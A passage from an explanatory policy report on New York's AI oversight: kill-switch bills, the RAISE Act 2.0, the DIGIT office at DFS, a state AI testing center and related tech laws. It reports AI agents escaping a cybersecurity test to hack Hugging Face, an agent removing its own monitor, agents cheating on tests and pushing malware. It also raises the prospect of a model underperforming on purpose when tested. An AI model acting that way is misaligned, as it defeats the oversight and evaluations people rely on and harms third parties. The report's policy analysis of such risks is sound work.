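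The federal bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a cybersecurity test, so the emergency power might not have covered them.

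### The TERMINATOR Act and RAISE Act 2.0

New York State Senator Patricia Fahy sponsored a bill called the Technical Evaluation, Risk Monitoring, Incident Notification, AI Testing, Oversight, and Response Act, or TERMINATOR Act. Clark (2026) wrote in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* that it would build on the state's AI safeguards "in several significant ways". "Response" in the bill's name could include a shutdown, but the name doesn't mention one.

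The bill is no longer active. The New York State Senate lists its status as "Stricken" in an entry dated September 18, 2026. In New York, a sponsor can withdraw a bill by having its enacting clause struck, and the legislature then can't pass it. Fahy could introduce a new version in 2027.

A later bill, the RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731), comes much closer to a shutdown power. Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October. It would let DIGIT limit the computing that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, which could mean restricting a model's deployment in New York.

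| | Who could act | What they could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (S8828) | Attorney General, in court | Seek penalties, with no express power to stop a model | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731) | DIGIT | Limit computing for training and automated research | In the Senate Rules Committee on November 2, 2026 |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731) | Attorney General, in court | Seek an order halting dangerous activity or deployment in New York | As above |
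| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |

DIGIT's power over computing would apply mainly before a model is released. If a company were using its models to design their successors faster than it could test them, DIGIT could slow the work down. But a finished model needs no more training, so a limit on training wouldn't take it offline. James would have to go to court to do that. In urgent cases, judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so, which is fast enough for many dangers but too slow for a cyberattack already under way.

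Officials also have to know a model is dangerous before they try to stop it. The bill would require independent, state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers had only limited access and a few days to investigate the Hugging Face incident. A judge would probably find a licensed examiner's report more persuasive than a company's summary or a regulator's suspicion.

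The bill would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on developing their models over three years, even if they have no public product. They would have to assess their risks every 90 days and tell regulators within 72 hours about significant increases in risk or in the automation of their research. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

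Daily penalties would change a company's calculations considerably. Under the current act, a company that skipped a month of promised tests to earn $50 million in profit would risk at most $1 million for a first violation. Under the new bill, a violation lasting 30 days could cost:

30 × $1 million = $30 million

The company would still come out $20 million ahead. If it did the same thing again, the maximum penalty would be $90 million, and it would lose money. For a very profitable model, a court order would stop the company more reliably than even these penalties.

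### What a developer would have to do

A duty to be able to shut down a model is partly an engineering requirement and partly an organizational one. The federal bill lists three different steps. Throttling a model slows it down or limits how much work it can do, suspending it stops it temporarily, and a full shutdown ends its operation.

Shutting down a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers is fairly simple, because the company can stop accepting requests. Agents are harder to shut down, because one agent may have started others or left ordinary software running on someone else's machines. Turning off the model would stop the agents from making new decisions, but it wouldn't necessarily stop programs they had already installed.

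The developer would need an up-to-date list of every place the model runs, including cloud companies' data centers and its own research systems. It would also need regular drills and staff who could act at night. It would have to keep the model from accessing the shutdown controls. In October, an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor during a coding task, and a kill switch on the same system might have been just as easy to remove.

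A shutdown could harm people too. A hospital that used the model to sort urgent test results, for example, would need another method within minutes. Throttling the model or blocking only its dangerous ability would sometimes be better.

Federal export controls led to such a shutdown in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, Tom's Hardware reported. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. A developer can take a hosted model offline, but an order aimed at some users may cut off all of them.

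### Models with public weights and models in other states

A developer can't shut down a model after publishing its weights, because anyone who downloaded them can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer. New York could order the developer to take down its download page, and perhaps order other websites to remove their copies, but the copies on private machines would keep working.

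A strict shutdown requirement could therefore amount to a ban on publishing a frontier model's weights, because no developer could comply after publication. Wiener's 2024 bill avoided this by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, which protected open models but left out the copies that are hardest to stop. Lawmakers have to choose between allowing open models and requiring that every copy can be shut down. Requiring developers to test a model before publishing its weights would probably do more good than requiring a shutdown ability that they lose on publication.

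New York may not be able to make a developer turn off a model that runs in another state, even though the developer is able to do so. If a model runs in a Texas data center and has users in every state, a New York court could order the company to block New York users. The company could roughly identify those users by their internet addresses, but some would get around the block with software that hides their location.

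The block also wouldn't protect New York from the model's users elsewhere. Someone in Ohio could still use it to attack a hospital network in Buffalo. To prevent that, the company would have to change or withdraw the model everywhere. It might do so, especially if a judge had just found the model dangerous, but an order limited to deployment in New York wouldn't require it.

### The case for and against

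Supporters base their case mainly on what AI agents did in 2026. In a September 3 statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) cited agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malware. Legislators from California and Illinois were among those who signed it. Snyder told StateScoop that models at every major frontier company had done things they weren't supposed to do, and that the race to build more advanced systems was outpacing the science of making them safe.

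These incidents are good evidence that companies don't fully control their agents. They are weaker evidence that the government needs the power to shut models down, because there is no sign that the companies refused to stop the agents once they knew about the problem. A stronger argument for that power is that a company might someday learn that a profitable model is dangerous and keep selling it. Competition would give the company a reason to delay withdrawing the model, and fines of the current size wouldn't deter it.

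Some opponents object to acting too soon. Senator Rand Paul blocked a kill switch bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy in September, citing its risks and the need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt, 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*). Others object to states acting on their own. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation, and that the most restrictive states shouldn't set national policy.

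A central shutdown switch would also have practical problems. It would attract hackers, who could use it to cut off millions of people at once. Officials could also misjudge a model, and an office as new as DIGIT may lack the expertise to recognize a false alarm. A federal agency would have wider reach and access to intelligence, so it would be a better choice to issue a nationwide emergency order, if Congress were willing to create such an agency.

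Most of these objections apply to a government's power to order a shutdown. They are much less convincing against a rule requiring developers to be able to turn off the models they host and to test that ability regularly. Large companies should be able to do this already, and New York could require it without deciding who may order a shutdown.

### Plans for January 2027

Hochul said on November 24, while signing a law on toys with AI chatbots, that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). Kill switches are an obvious candidate for the address because she raised them in September, but her announcement doesn't commit her to seeking any particular power.

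New York's legislature works in two-year terms, and bills that haven't passed by the end of 2026 expire, so Gounardes and Wright will have to reintroduce the RAISE Act 2.0. If they do so in January, Hochul could support it, negotiate a weaker version as she did in 2025, or put her own proposal in the budget.

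## Who runs the office, and is it equipped for the work?

DIGIT's most senior known employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer whom Hochul introduced as deputy director on September 21, 2026. He works under Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent of DFS. Hochul hasn't announced a director, and news reports on the office don't include a budget or headcount.

DFS has long licensed companies, handled security incidents and written technical rules, but it has much less experience judging whether an AI model is dangerous. DIGIT will probably depend on a new research center at Binghamton University for those judgments, but the center has no known legal power to make companies hand over their models.

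### The people in charge

Gilman was head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and is an adjunct professor of compliance at Fordham Law School, Spangler reported. Theta Lake's software helps companies, many of them financial firms, check employees' messages and video calls for rule-breaking. Gilman therefore knows how companies respond to a regulator's demands, which should help him spot a document that complies with a rule but reveals little. He isn't an AI researcher, so the office will need other people to judge technical claims.

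DIGIT opened its registration portal seven weeks after Hochul introduced Gilman. He was the office's first full-time hire, so other DFS employees may have done much of the work.

Asrow has led DFS since October 2025. *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026), her written testimony to lawmakers, describes more than 15 years in and around financial services. At the Federal Reserve, she worked on emerging risks, including AI and data privacy. She joined DFS in 2022 and ran its Research and Innovation Division, which supervises virtual-currency companies. She also developed the department's 2024 guidance on AI and, at the end of 2025, introduced its first policy on how staff may use AI.

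This is more experience with AI than most heads of financial regulators have. But the guidance covers how banks, insurers and virtual-currency companies use AI, for example to set insurance prices, while DIGIT has to deal with the companies that build the models.

Asrow told lawmakers in February that DIGIT would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS". The law Hochul signed a month later puts it more firmly under the department. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes "a new office within" DFS, and under S8828 the office reports to the superintendent. Asrow, or her successor, can therefore overrule whoever becomes director. A permanent superintendent would need the state Senate's approval.

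DIGIT has no published headcount, and outsiders can't tell whether any of its employees has ever tested an AI model. The companies pay the office's costs, so its budget matters to them too.

### Why a financial regulator?

Hochul didn't explain the choice of DFS in her January book. The most likely reason is that DFS already does most of the kinds of administrative work the RAISE Act requires. It licenses companies, bills them for the cost of supervising them, receives confidential reports and writes detailed rules. A new agency would have had to set all of this up before January 1.

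The governor's control over who receives incident reports may also have mattered. The June 2025 bill would have sent them to the state's homeland security agency and the Attorney General, whom the governor doesn't appoint. The final law sends them to a department whose head the governor appoints.

DFS also learns about some of the damage that AI does, because banks and insurers must report serious cyberattacks to the department within 72 hours. If a bank reported that an AI agent had broken into its payment system, and a developer told DIGIT the same week that it had lost control of an agent, staff in one department could connect the two reports much faster than staff in separate agencies.

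DFS has already told the banks and insurers it supervises that the launch of a powerful AI model can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. DIGIT's staff will read the developers' assessments of the same models, so they could help DFS decide when such a warning is needed.

The main disadvantage is that DIGIT's work is a small part of what DFS does. In her testimony, Asrow named affordability, innovation and stability as her priorities, and she spent several pages on the price of insurance but only two sentences on DIGIT. A superintendent faced with a failing insurer and a vague safety framework in the same week will probably deal with the insurer first.

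### DFS's record on cybersecurity

DFS's cybersecurity regulation, first issued in 2017, requires banks, insurers and other licensed companies to assess their risks, protect their systems, test their defenses and report incidents. Senior executives must certify each year that the company complied, or acknowledge where it didn't. The largest companies also need independent audits, although their own internal auditors can carry them out.

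The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) amended the rule, effective November 1, 2023, after finding in hundreds of investigations that companies could do a great deal to protect themselves. Asrow testified that DFS finished phasing in the amendments in November 2025. DIGIT will need the same willingness to learn from incidents and tighten its rules, because the law it works under is so vague.

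DFS also enforces the rule against individual companies. Order Express, a money services business in Chicago, agreed to pay the department $250,000 for violations that came to light after a ransomware attack in 2022, according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.)

DIGIT couldn't handle a similar case against an AI company in the same way. If a laboratory ignored the security promises in its own framework and hackers stole its model weights as a result, the Attorney General would have to sue. DIGIT can issue fines only over registration, at $1,000 a day, so a company would have to stay unregistered for 250 days to owe as much as Order Express paid.

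*New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* (Pape, 2026) reports that DFS also alerted banks to a flaw in a vendor's software in August 2026, then acknowledged that some of the companies it oversees had been affected. If a developer reported a new way for agents to escape a test, DIGIT could describe the weakness to other developers, who might share it, without naming the company.

### Its record on virtual currency

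DFS has licensed virtual-currency companies since 2015, when few regulators understood the technology. Asrow testified that under her leadership the department tripled the size of the team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million.

She also told lawmakers that New York's system is "regarded as the strongest in the world". She ran it for four years, so this isn't an independent assessment. Some companies found the license too burdensome, and the exchange Kraken left New York in 2015 rather than apply for one.

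The team's growth is encouraging for DIGIT because it shows that DFS can build expertise in a new industry. But DFS has much more legal power over virtual-currency companies than over AI developers. It can refuse a virtual-currency company permission to do business in New York, examine its records and take away its license, while an AI developer only has to file a form and pay a fee.

### Which skills carry over to AI models

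| DIGIT's task | DFS's experience | What DIGIT still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Register companies and bill them | Extensive | Ways to find companies that should have registered |
| Receive urgent incident reports | Extensive, for cyberattacks | People who can interpret an AI agent's logs |
| Judge how companies protect model weights | Considerable, from its cybersecurity rule | Knowledge of how AI laboratories store and run their models |
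| Judge tests of whether a model helps with weapons | Little | Biologists, chemists and specialists in testing models |
| Judge whether a model might deceive its developer | Little | AI safety researchers |

When a bank says it holds enough capital, an examiner can check the figure against its accounts and a legal minimum. AI companies have no agreed measure of how close a model is to being able to help someone build a weapon, and the RAISE Act lets each company choose its own thresholds.

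Suppose a company asks 40 people without scientific training to plan the steps for making a dangerous virus, and gives half of them an AI model to help. Five of the 20 people with the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 without it. The company reports that the model made no statistically significant difference.

The statement is true but not very reassuring, because with groups this small, the test would usually miss an effect even if the model doubled the success rate from 15% to 30%. A reviewer should also ask whether the company had switched off the model's safeguards for the test, whether the participants knew how to use the model well, and how much time they had. A model might also perform worse on purpose if it recognized that it was being tested. A bank examiner would be used to asking skeptical questions but might not know which ones to ask here.

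DFS is also still modernizing its systems. In March 2025, it launched DFS Connect, a portal intended to replace "outdated, fragmented systems" over three years (Insurance Journal, 2025). DIGIT will hold descriptions of how models got past their safeguards, and it should be especially careful about storing them on any of the older systems.

### The center at Binghamton

Hochul wants outside scientists to supply much of the missing expertise. On November 10, she launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) to test frontier models, do research and train specialists in AI safety. Her office called the testing "independent" in a news release, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026).

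The center is a network of more than 80 scientists who will stay at their own universities. Its interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a FingerLakes1.com report, also describes plans to recruit nationally in areas such as computer security, biosecurity, how models work internally, and how to make them behave as intended.

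These are almost exactly the skills DFS lacks. Morrisett and Wing are both computer scientists who have long researched how to make software reliable. But they already have demanding jobs, and the center is only starting to recruit, while companies' first frameworks are due on January 1. DIGIT may not get much help from the center in the first few months.

Binghamton University probably couldn't have done the work alone. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* lists five examples of its faculty's AI research. One concerns making large models more secure and reliable. The others include service robots for visually impaired people, online hate speech and the detection of AI-generated content.

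The state has also oversold how new the center is. In January, SUNY called it the first independent AI research center at any American public university (*Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center*, 2026). The University of California, Berkeley, also a public university, has had a center for AI safety research since 2016.

### The center's money

The center's initial funding is $55 million. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and SUNY committed $25 million.

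According to an undated Binghamton University page, the $30 million covers the center's leadership, researchers and research, while the $25 million is for a building and equipment. The university calls the $25 million "proposed" and says the center will use a temporary building while the university seeks state money for a permanent one. By November, the FingerLakes1.com report listed the $25 million as an existing SUNY investment, alongside an unspecified amount of further state support.

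$30 million isn't much for a network this large. If the center divided all of it equally among 80 scientists over five years, each would get:

$30 million ÷ 80 ÷ 5 = $75,000 a year

That could pay for a research assistant or some of a professor's time, but not for a large team testing models every day. Their universities will presumably keep paying most of the scientists' salaries, and the center can use Empire AI's supercomputer.

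The center's funding is a good reason to trust it, since the main donor doesn't run a frontier laboratory. But Binghamton University expects the center to work with industry partners. The center's findings would be harder to trust if a company whose models it tests paid for some of its research, so it should publish any such payments.

Secunda also chairs the board of Empire AI, a consortium that the RAISE Act exempts. Empire AI supplies the center's computers and Secunda is the center's largest donor, so the center could find it awkward to criticize the consortium.

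### What the center can review and test

Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that researchers will evaluate companies' safety frameworks as well as their models. The frameworks are easier to review because companies must publish them. Researchers could, for example, compare two companies' thresholds for biological risk and tell DIGIT if one is much looser.

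They will have more difficulty with confidential material, which DIGIT is allowed to share with other government bodies. A SUNY researcher might count as part of such a body, but Cornell and Columbia are private universities, so it isn't clear that Morrisett or Wing could read the reports. DIGIT could perhaps hire such people as consultants. Settling this by regulation before a serious incident would be safer.

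Testing is harder still. Hochul argued at the launch that New York couldn't afford to rely on what AI companies said about themselves, and Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, describes a center that will check the companies' work. However, the RAISE Act doesn't mention the center or require any company to let outsiders test a model. What the center can do therefore depends on the kind of model:

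- It can download models with public weights and run them on Empire AI's computers, without asking anyone.
- It can test a commercial chatbot as a customer, but many companies' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company could close the account.
- It can test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, only if the company agrees.

CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that researchers will examine whether AI systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. They can learn a lot about all three as ordinary customers, but not how a company's strongest internal model behaves, which is one of the most important things for DIGIT to know. A supercomputer doesn't help with that, because researchers would need the model's weights to run it, and the company keeps those.

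Companies might still cooperate, because a favorable report from well-known scientists would be good publicity and a refusal could look bad. But a company with something to hide can refuse, which makes voluntary testing least useful in those cases. A company that agrees to testing could also give the center only a few days or require it to get permission before publishing.

DIGIT probably couldn't close this gap by issuing a rule, since the act lets it add requirements for reporting and publication but not for access to models. It could at least require companies to report whether they had refused a request from the center, and why.

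### Is the office too small?

Few companies will register, so a small staff could at least read everything they send. Suppose there are eight large developers, and in a year each one publishes a framework, sends four summaries of internal risks and releases six models with a report on each:

8 × (1 + 4 + 6) = 88 documents a year

This is fewer than two a week. Some will be well over a hundred pages, but five or six capable people could study them all closely.

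Those people would also have to write regulations, look for companies that haven't registered, deal with smaller developers and answer calls at night when something goes wrong. A small DIGIT can review documents well, but it can't also serve as a testing agency, because checking a claim takes far more work than reading it. Repeating one biological-risk test could take a specialist team weeks.

DFS can expand a team when it wants to. Asrow testified that its Insurance Frauds Bureau had grown by 28% in six months. Because developers pay DIGIT's costs, new hires needn't cost taxpayers more, although lawmakers still have to authorize the spending. Pay is a harder problem, because people who can evaluate frontier models can earn several times a state salary at the companies that build them. Borrowing professors from the center may therefore work better than trying to hire similarly skilled people.

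### Does it rely too much on what companies report?

DIGIT learns about companies' internal risks mainly from the companies' own summaries, but lying in them is risky. A large developer that misleads the office about catastrophic risk can face a penalty, and an employee who knows the truth can contact the Attorney General. The center's tests of public models could also expose a summary that doesn't match how a model behaves.

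These checks work better against false statements than against incomplete ones. DIGIT could borrow from DFS's cybersecurity rule, under which named executives take responsibility for a company's yearly statement. It could propose that a senior executive certify each summary as complete and keep the records behind it. The signer would then have a personal reason to ask what the staff had left out. The company might challenge the rule in court, but it would resemble the reporting requirements that the act lets DIGIT consider.

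### Does industry funding compromise it?

Regulators funded by fees have sometimes been too lenient with the companies that pay them. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the banks it oversaw. Banks could switch regulators by changing their type of charter, so the agency had a reason to keep them happy. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to it in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

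AI developers can't shop around in the same way. New York has only one such office, and a company must pay its share even if it dislikes DIGIT's decisions. The only way to avoid paying is to stay out of New York, which few companies would do over a fee. Industry funding could even make DIGIT stronger, because its budget can grow with its work.

Companies could more easily influence DIGIT through its need for their knowledge. If the only people who can explain a new testing method work for the laboratory that invented it, DIGIT's staff may accept that laboratory's view of what counts as safe. DIGIT therefore needs experts who don't depend on the companies, and the center is its best source of them. Staff who hope to work for a company later may also be reluctant to annoy it. A waiting period before they can join a company they have overseen would help.

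## Does the office oversee New York's other technology laws?

No, DIGIT's only legal task is to carry out the RAISE Act. In January 2026 Hochul promised a central body for digital safety, but no known statute, executive order or DFS document gives the office that role. The 2026 budget gave it about half the money she asked for and no known new powers. Attorney General Letitia James enforces the state's laws on companion chatbots, prices set with personal data, AI performers in advertisements, addictive social media feeds and children's data.

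### What the RAISE Act assigns to DIGIT

The New York State Senate text of S8828 defines the office as one "tasked with implementation of this article", meaning article 44-B of the general business law, which contains only the RAISE Act. DIGIT may adopt rules only to implement that article, and its yearly report recommends changes only to the RAISE Act.

If DIGIT required every companion chatbot to remind its users once an hour that they are talking to a machine, a company could challenge the rule, and a court would very likely strike it down, because the RAISE Act isn't about companion chatbots. New York's courts don't let agencies make policy on subjects the legislature hasn't given them. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council had adopted after lawmakers failed to agree on any.

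A product doesn't come under DIGIT's oversight just because it runs on a frontier model. If a companion chatbot ran on one and its operator had no plan for responding to users who talked about suicide, James could sue the operator. DIGIT would have no part in the case unless the model had also caused a critical safety incident, and one user's death probably wouldn't qualify.

The office can still help enforce other laws by passing on what it learns. Suppose a developer reported that thieves had stolen a model's weights, used the model to injure someone, and also copied millions of children's conversations. DIGIT could send the report to James, and nothing in the RAISE Act would stop her from using it to investigate how the company had handled the children's data. But DIGIT couldn't open that investigation itself, and James has no duty to tell the office what she finds.

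### What the budget changed

The New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report* lists $10.4 million for DIGIT, which is about 2% of DFS's operating budget. Hochul had asked for $21.2 million.

An appropriation allows an office to spend money but doesn't give it authority over companies. That authority would normally come from the policy bills that pass with the budget. The policy changes listed for DFS deal mostly with insurance, and none of them extends DIGIT's role. Lawmakers left out Hochul's proposed rules for data brokers, which would have given DFS a privacy law to administer alongside the RAISE Act.

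They could have used the budget to widen DIGIT's role. They had used the previous year's budget to enact the rules on companion chatbots, taking provisions from two bills, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*.

The administration was still describing a much broader office during budget negotiations. On February 26, Asrow told lawmakers that DIGIT would be the "central, authoritative body" described in Hochul's January book. She presented it as consumer protection for people who use online tools to work, pay bills and keep in touch with their families. But in September, Hochul introduced Marc Gilman as deputy director with the job of overseeing the rollout of the RAISE Act, Spangler reported.

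A $10.4 million budget suits an office that administers one law better than an office that administers six. Lawmakers may have cut the request for that reason, but they may also have expected DIGIT to start slowly and spend little in its first year.

The way New York pays for DIGIT would also make it hard to expand the office informally. Section 1428 lets DFS bill large frontier developers only for the cost of administering the RAISE Act. If DIGIT spent the full $10.4 million on that work and eight companies split the cost equally, each would owe:

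$10.4 million ÷ 8 = $1.3 million

If the office spent a quarter of its budget on chatbots and pricing instead, DFS could bill the eight companies for only $7.8 million, or $975,000 each. The other $2.6 million would need another source. DFS raises most of its money from the banks and insurers it supervises, and they would have good reason to object to paying for social media oversight.

### AI work elsewhere in DFS

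DFS regulates some uses of AI outside the RAISE Act, under its older powers over financial companies. At the start of December 2026, Asrow asked companies how they use AI agents that deal with consumers, and what risks and safeguards they see. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the questions cover what the agents are for, what data they use, how companies control the agents' actions, and what cybersecurity risks the agents create.

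Asrow issued the request as head of DFS and said the answers would inform the department's future policy. Some of the companies could hear from both DIGIT and the rest of the department. If a frontier developer offered an agent that moved money between a customer's accounts, Asrow might ask about its safeguards against mistaken payments, while DIGIT would read the developer's framework for catastrophic risk. Staff can easily compare the two responses because both go to the same department. But any resulting payment rules would be based on New York's financial laws and wouldn't make DIGIT responsible for AI in general.

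### The laws that DIGIT was expected to coordinate

The law firm Ogletree Deakins wrote in the National Law Review in February that it expected DIGIT to coordinate online safety and technology governance in line with recent laws on social media, pricing, synthetic performers and chatbots.

New York had enacted all of these laws by the time of the speech, and enforcing them falls to the Attorney General:

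| Law | Main duty | In force | Maximum civil penalty | Known rulings and investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion law | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and remind users that they aren't talking to a person | November 5, 2025 | $15,000 a day | None |
| Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Tell customers when an algorithm set a price using their personal data | November 10, 2025 | $1,000 per violation | Judge dismissed retailers' challenge in October 2025; James investigated Instacart |
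| Synthetic performer law | Disclose AI-generated performers in advertisements | June 9, 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 | None |
| SAFE for Kids Act | Get a parent's consent before showing minors addictive feeds | 180 days after the Attorney General's final rules | $5,000 per violation | None |
| New York Child Data Protection Act | Limit the collection, use and sale of data on people under 18 | June 20, 2025 | $5,000 per violation | None |

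Only the laws on companion chatbots, pricing and children's data were in force when Hochul announced DIGIT. She had signed the synthetic performer law a month earlier, but advertisers had until June to comply. The rules on feeds were still in draft.

**New York's companion chatbot law** covers programs that imitate a continuing human relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking about a user's feelings without being prompted. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues, that the companion isn't human. The law protects adults as well as children.

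It isn't clear how far the law covers general-purpose assistants. Many remember earlier conversations and will discuss a user's personal life at length, but companies sell them mainly as tools for work and study. If James classified one as a companion under the law and its developer disagreed, a court would have to decide.

**Prices set with personal data.** A shop that uses an algorithm to set a price from a customer's personal data must display this notice with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". For example, an online grocer may charge one customer $4.59 for a box of cereal and another $4.99 because the second customer rarely compares prices, but it must show the notice.

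The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued to stop the law. It argued that New York was forcing shops to make a statement that would alarm customers about ordinary discounts. A federal trial judge, Jed Rakoff, dismissed the case on October 8, 2025. Governments have more freedom to require businesses to state facts than opinions, and Rakoff held that the required statement was factual and uncontroversial.

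James was investigating the grocery delivery company Instacart in January over claims that it charged shoppers significantly different prices for the same product, Axios reported. Different prices alone wouldn't prove a violation of the disclosure law, because a company that assigned prices at random to see what people would pay wouldn't be using personal data to set them and wouldn't need the notice.

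**Synthetic performers.** Advertisers must clearly disclose when they knowingly use an AI-generated performer that is meant to look like a real human but isn't recognizable as any actual person. Audio advertisements are exempt. So are advertisements for films, games and similar works, if the performer appears the same way in the work. A $1,000 penalty is small compared with the cost of a national campaign, so the law will probably work best on advertisers that care about their reputations.

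**Addictive feeds.** The SAFE for Kids Act restricts feeds that use data about a minor to select what that minor sees. A 15-year-old could still see friends' posts in the order they appeared. Platforms would also need a parent's consent to send a minor notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m. The law lets the Attorney General decide how platforms must check ages and get consent, and James published draft rules in September 2025. Hochul signed the law in June 2024, but it has not taken effect because it depends on those rules.

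**Children's data.** For children under 13, the Child Data Protection Act follows the federal rules, which generally require a parent's consent. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 must give informed consent themselves, unless the company strictly needs the data for a purpose the law allows, such as providing the service the teenager asked for or keeping it secure. A drawing app could store a 14-year-old's pictures, but it couldn't sell their location to an advertiser without permission.

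### How the penalties compare with DIGIT's

Several of these laws have more serious penalties than the ones DIGIT can impose. A chatbot operator that had no procedure for suicidal users for 60 days could owe:

60 × $15,000 = $900,000

DIGIT could fine a large frontier developer $60,000 for registering 60 days late. James would have to sue the chatbot operator to get the larger sum, but she can also ask the judge to order it to stop breaking the law.

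A company with both a frontier model and a popular app for teenagers may face larger penalties under the older privacy law, for mishandling children's data, than under the RAISE Act. If it sold the data of 10,000 children and a court treated each child as a separate violation, the maximum would be $50 million. A court might count violations differently, though, and judges rarely impose the maximum.

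### The laws that James doesn't enforce

James and DIGIT are not responsible for all of New York's technology rules. District attorneys prosecute people for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the Office of Information Technology Services sets policy on how state agencies use AI.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that rely heavily on software to screen job candidates must have it audited for bias and tell candidates that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but not very effectively. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies.

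Insurance is another exception. The pricing law exempts insurers and many other financial companies, which DFS can regulate through its own rules. The department's 2024 guidance on AI covers insurers' pricing, and the 2026 budget barred auto insurers from setting rates by a driver's occupation, education, home ownership or individual zip code, although they may still consider these factors for discounts. Complaints about prices set by algorithms go to James if they concern groceries and to DFS if they concern car insurance, rather than to DIGIT.

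### What central coordination could add

James can already use her new ASSET Unit to coordinate the laws she enforces. When a harm doesn't fit a specific law, she can also use a general one, the FAIR Business Practices Act. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), only the Attorney General can sue over unfair or abusive conduct under the act, while private lawsuits remain limited to deceptive practices. The act also removed the courts' requirement that conduct challenged by the Attorney General be aimed at consumers or affect the public at large. For example, James could act for a small bakery if an AI advertising service used abusive terms to trap it in a contract.

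DIGIT might add little, for example, to coordination between the children's laws. A platform that checks ages for the SAFE for Kids Act will learn that some of its users are 15. The Child Data Protection Act then applies to those users because the platform knows they are minors, even if it isn't aimed at minors. Companies would benefit from one set of instructions covering both laws, but James writes the rules for both and can publish such instructions herself.

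DIGIT could contribute more by supplying technical help. Its investigators might test whether a shop used personal data to set its prices by creating 200 customer accounts that were identical except for their shopping histories, then comparing the prices each one saw. They could also pose as a suicidal user with 20 chatbots and record which ones offered a crisis line. People who can design these tests would be useful to James, to DFS's insurance staff and to New York City's regulators, each of whom may have too little work to justify hiring a full team.

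A central office could also take complaints from people who don't know which law applies. A parent whose child had a disturbing conversation with a chatbot on a gaming site shouldn't have to work out whether the problem concerns companion software, data or age checks. The need for this is growing. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that lawmakers spent the 2026 session on particular uses of AI rather than on its developers.

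A November survey by an association of state technology chiefs, cited by StateScoop, found that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives. Many of those officials lacked the staff, money and authority to oversee AI across their governments, and 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget. DIGIT has a budget, so its main problem is authority.

### What new legislation it would need

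Hochul could arrange the simplest kind of coordination without a new law. She could order state agencies to meet regularly, with DIGIT in the chair, and ask the office to publish a plain guide to the state's technology laws. Her order wouldn't bind James, New York City or the district attorneys, but they could choose to take part. Anything that affected companies directly would need a statute:

| Possible role for DIGIT | Does it need a new law? |
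|---|---|
| Publish a guide to the state's technology laws | Probably not |
| Advise James on technical questions | No, if she agrees |
| Pass complaints to the right agency | Probably not, but the agency wouldn't have to act |
| Bill companies for work on other laws | Yes |
| Demand documents from chatbot or social media companies | Yes |
| Write rules under the other laws | Yes |
| Fine companies that break them | Yes |

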